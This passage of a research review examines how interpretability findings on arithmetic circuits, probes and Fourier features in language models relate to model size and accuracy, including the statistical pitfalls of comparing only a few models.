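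How accurate a circuit appears also depends on how researchers test it. Keeping all of a selected component's outgoing connections, rather than only those the search selected, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) tries to transfer circuits from smaller models to larger ones. In one comparison, a circuit transferred from Llama-3 1B to 8B had a faithfulness of 0.38, compared with 0.94 for a circuit found directly in the 8B model and 0.25 for a baseline. The paper reports this as 41.0% recovery, but the transferred circuit closes only about 19% of the gap between the baseline and the direct circuit. Under another scoring method, a circuit transferred from 1B to 3B did better than the one found directly (0.51 versus 0.35), so the directly found circuit isn't always a reliable standard.

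Patching may also become less effective when larger models spread a computation over more components. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) repeated the same patching experiment on nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Attention had its main effect about 60% to 70% of the way through the layers at every size, but patching it restored less of the behaviour in larger models. The paper concludes that the circuit becomes more distributed rather than disappearing. It didn't refilter the prompts for each model, so differences in how the models respond to them could also explain part of the drop. If arithmetic circuits spread out in the same way, patching a few components would underestimate how much a large model depends on the whole mechanism.

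### Readable relations and the model's own answers

*Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) measured both structure and behaviour at four sizes of one model family, using a task outside arithmetic. The models were given technical drawings written as text, with lines, circles and other elements described by numbers. The researchers used one probe to predict the relation between two elements, such as parallel, tangent or none, and another to predict whether the constraints on the whole drawing leave it free to change, fix it exactly or over-determine it. They also asked the model to name the relation between the two elements.

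All three tests were scored by macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and weights every category equally. The guessing baseline is 0.125 for relations and 0.333 for the whole drawing.

| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the relation | 0.678 | 0.691 | 0.694 | 0.709 |
| Same probe, random weights | 0.489 | 0.483 | 0.475 | 0.516 |
| Probe for the whole drawing | 0.718 | 0.732 | 0.739 | 0.727 |
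| Same probe, random weights | 0.676 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.686 |
| Model's own answer for the relation | 0.095 | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.257 |

The probe score for the relation rises slightly with each increase in model size, while the score for the whole drawing peaks at 3B. Probe scores don't measure how much a model uses what it represents, so the peak isn't evidence that larger models use it less. The probe for the whole drawing also scores almost as high on networks with random weights, so most of its score doesn't depend on anything the models learned.

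The models' own answers are worse than guessing up to 3B and then improve sharply at 7B. The probe for the relation improves by only 0.015 between these two sizes, so its score didn't predict the jump. The smaller models seem to struggle partly with expressing the answer. After Liang and colleagues trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-3B on 400 examples, its score rose from 0.089 to 0.637. The adapter could also have changed how the model represents relations, so this doesn't prove that the original model only lacked a way to report them.

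Liang and colleagues ran patching experiments on only three models, each from a different family, and scored the patches by the probe's predictions rather than the model's answers. We therefore can't use their study to compare causal use across the four sizes.

Their results also show that models of similar size can differ in how well they answer. Across five models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the probe for the relation scored between 0.709 and 0.725 on the problems used to test the models' own answers. Those answers scored from 0.028 in Mistral-7B, which gave the same label 99.8% of the time, to 0.344 in Qwen3.5-9B, a wider range than across the four sizes of Qwen2.5.

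### Near-ideal Fourier structure at 20% accuracy

Hongchao Zhang's project page *LLM Internals for Math Reasoning*, which has not been peer reviewed, compares Fourier structure directly with accuracy. Zhang tested small pretrained models on addition modulo 59 and measured how strongly the Fourier power in their representations concentrates in particular frequencies, a measure on which random data scores 0.085.

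| Model | Fourier concentration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.355 | 0.03% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.373 | 3.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.382 | not reported |
| Pythia-410M | 0.398 | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.450 | 45.2% |
| Small network trained on the task | 0.976 | 100% |

The 0.99 correlation between structure and accuracy that the page highlights is for Qwen2.5-0.5B alone, and the page doesn't explain which data points it compares. Across the models, accuracy doesn't consistently rise with structure. Pythia-410M has more structure than SmolLM2-135M but gets nothing right. Within the Pythia family, structure increases with size while accuracy stays at zero. This is the reverse of the saturation problem, because when every model fails, accuracy can't be used to tell whether better structure helps.

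The prompt also has a large effect on accuracy. Qwen2.5-0.5B got 37% of sums right with a plain prompt and 100% when the prompt included worked examples. But Pythia-410M got no more than 2% right with any of six prompts.

Zhang then trained Pythia-70M with a loss that rewards Fourier structure. Fourier concentration rose from 0.38 to 0.957, close to the level in the small network that solves the task, but accuracy peaked at 20.3% and then collapsed. Zhang's explanation is that the rest of the network could not use the changed embeddings. This would fit the months experiment by Todd and colleagues, in which training on circles doubled accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B. That model's later layers already used such circles to add. The two experiments differ in task and training method as well as model size, so they only suggest that cleaner structure helps more once a model can compute with it.

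In a later experiment on word problems, Zhang trained linear decoders to identify the relations between quantities. The decoders scored between 0.95 and 1.00 in models with up to 14 billion weights, whether the model's answer was right or wrong. This measure is also saturated, so it can't separate right from wrong answers within a model.

### What a handful of model sizes can show

Studies of model size usually include only three to five models. With so few, a strong correlation can easily arise by chance. Suppose a researcher ranks *n* models by structure and again by accuracy, and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Spearman's rank correlation is

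$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

If structure and accuracy were unrelated, ranking five models by each would still give a correlation of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders. For any ranking by structure, one order by accuracy matches it exactly (ρ = 1) and four differ only by a swap of two neighbouring models (ρ = 0.9), which makes 5 of the 120.

| Models | Possible orders | Chance of a perfect match | Chance of at most one swap of neighbours |
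|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 16.7% | 50% |
| 4 | 24 | 4.2% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 120 | 0.8% | 4.2% |

The risk grows when researchers try many measures. If they test ten independent measures that have nothing to do with accuracy on five models, the chance that at least one of them reaches 0.9 is about 35%. Probing many remainders, layers and token positions can easily produce ten measures, although they won't be fully independent.

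A single model can also change the sign of the correlation. In the study by Liang and colleagues, the Pearson correlation on matched problems between the probe for the relation and the model's own answers is −0.96 across the three smaller Qwen2.5 models, but +0.74 when the 7B model is included. The rank correlation across all four is only 0.2.

Testing more models would reduce these problems but wouldn't remove the effect of size. Any two quantities that rise with size have a perfect rank correlation, whether or not one affects the other. In the three Llama models, κ for the last digit rises from 99.8 to 100.0 while accuracy on multiplication in symbols rises from 21.0% to 75.4%, so ρ is 1. For κ of the remainder modulo 3, ρ is also 1, although there is no evidence that these models need that remainder to multiply.

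One way around this is to measure the link within each model and then compare its strength across sizes. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) has a suitable method. It gives the model a problem with the sign flipped, replaces the activations of a number circuit at the last token with those from the original problem, and measures how much of the model's original preference returns. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the patch restored more of that preference on problems the model answered correctly, and the relation was statistically significant in 32. Difficult problems might weaken the circuit's effect and lower accuracy for separate reasons, so the correlation doesn't prove that a weak circuit causes the errors. Each model contributes many problems, so the correlation can be calculated separately for each model, and doing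 this at several sizes would show whether the link gets stronger or weaker.

The Llama series above combines two releases, so its models may differ in training data as well as size. Comparisons across families also change the tokenizer, which may be why Juan and colleagues found a much larger causal role for Fourier features in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma4-12B-it. The Pythia models would better isolate the effect of size because they share training text and a tokenizer. They also cover a useful range of ability, since Pythia-6.9B got most sums right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests.

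### How large the causally tested models are

Researchers have intervened successfully on Fourier features in pretrained models with up to about 8 billion weights, the size of the Llama model that Feucht and colleagues studied. In Gemma4-12B-it, the largest model in which Juan and colleagues tested such features, steering with them mostly failed. They also swapped number representations in Ministral-3-14B, but did not test how much of the effect came from Fourier features.

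Causal tests that use patching on other tasks have reached models much larger than any in which Fourier features have been tested. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) applies the same set of patching experiments to Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion weights, which handle images as well as text. It searches for the relevant attention heads separately in each model. Ma and Rui's patching experiments on rhyme included Llama-3.1-70B.

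Probes have been used on much larger models, up to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, about 56 times as many as Gemma4-12B-it. Nobody has published a causal test of Fourier features on a model between those two sizes. The last digit of a number can be read almost perfectly from DeepSeek-V3's embeddings, but it is unknown whether the model uses those features to add. Outside researchers can study only the answers of models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because their activations are not public.
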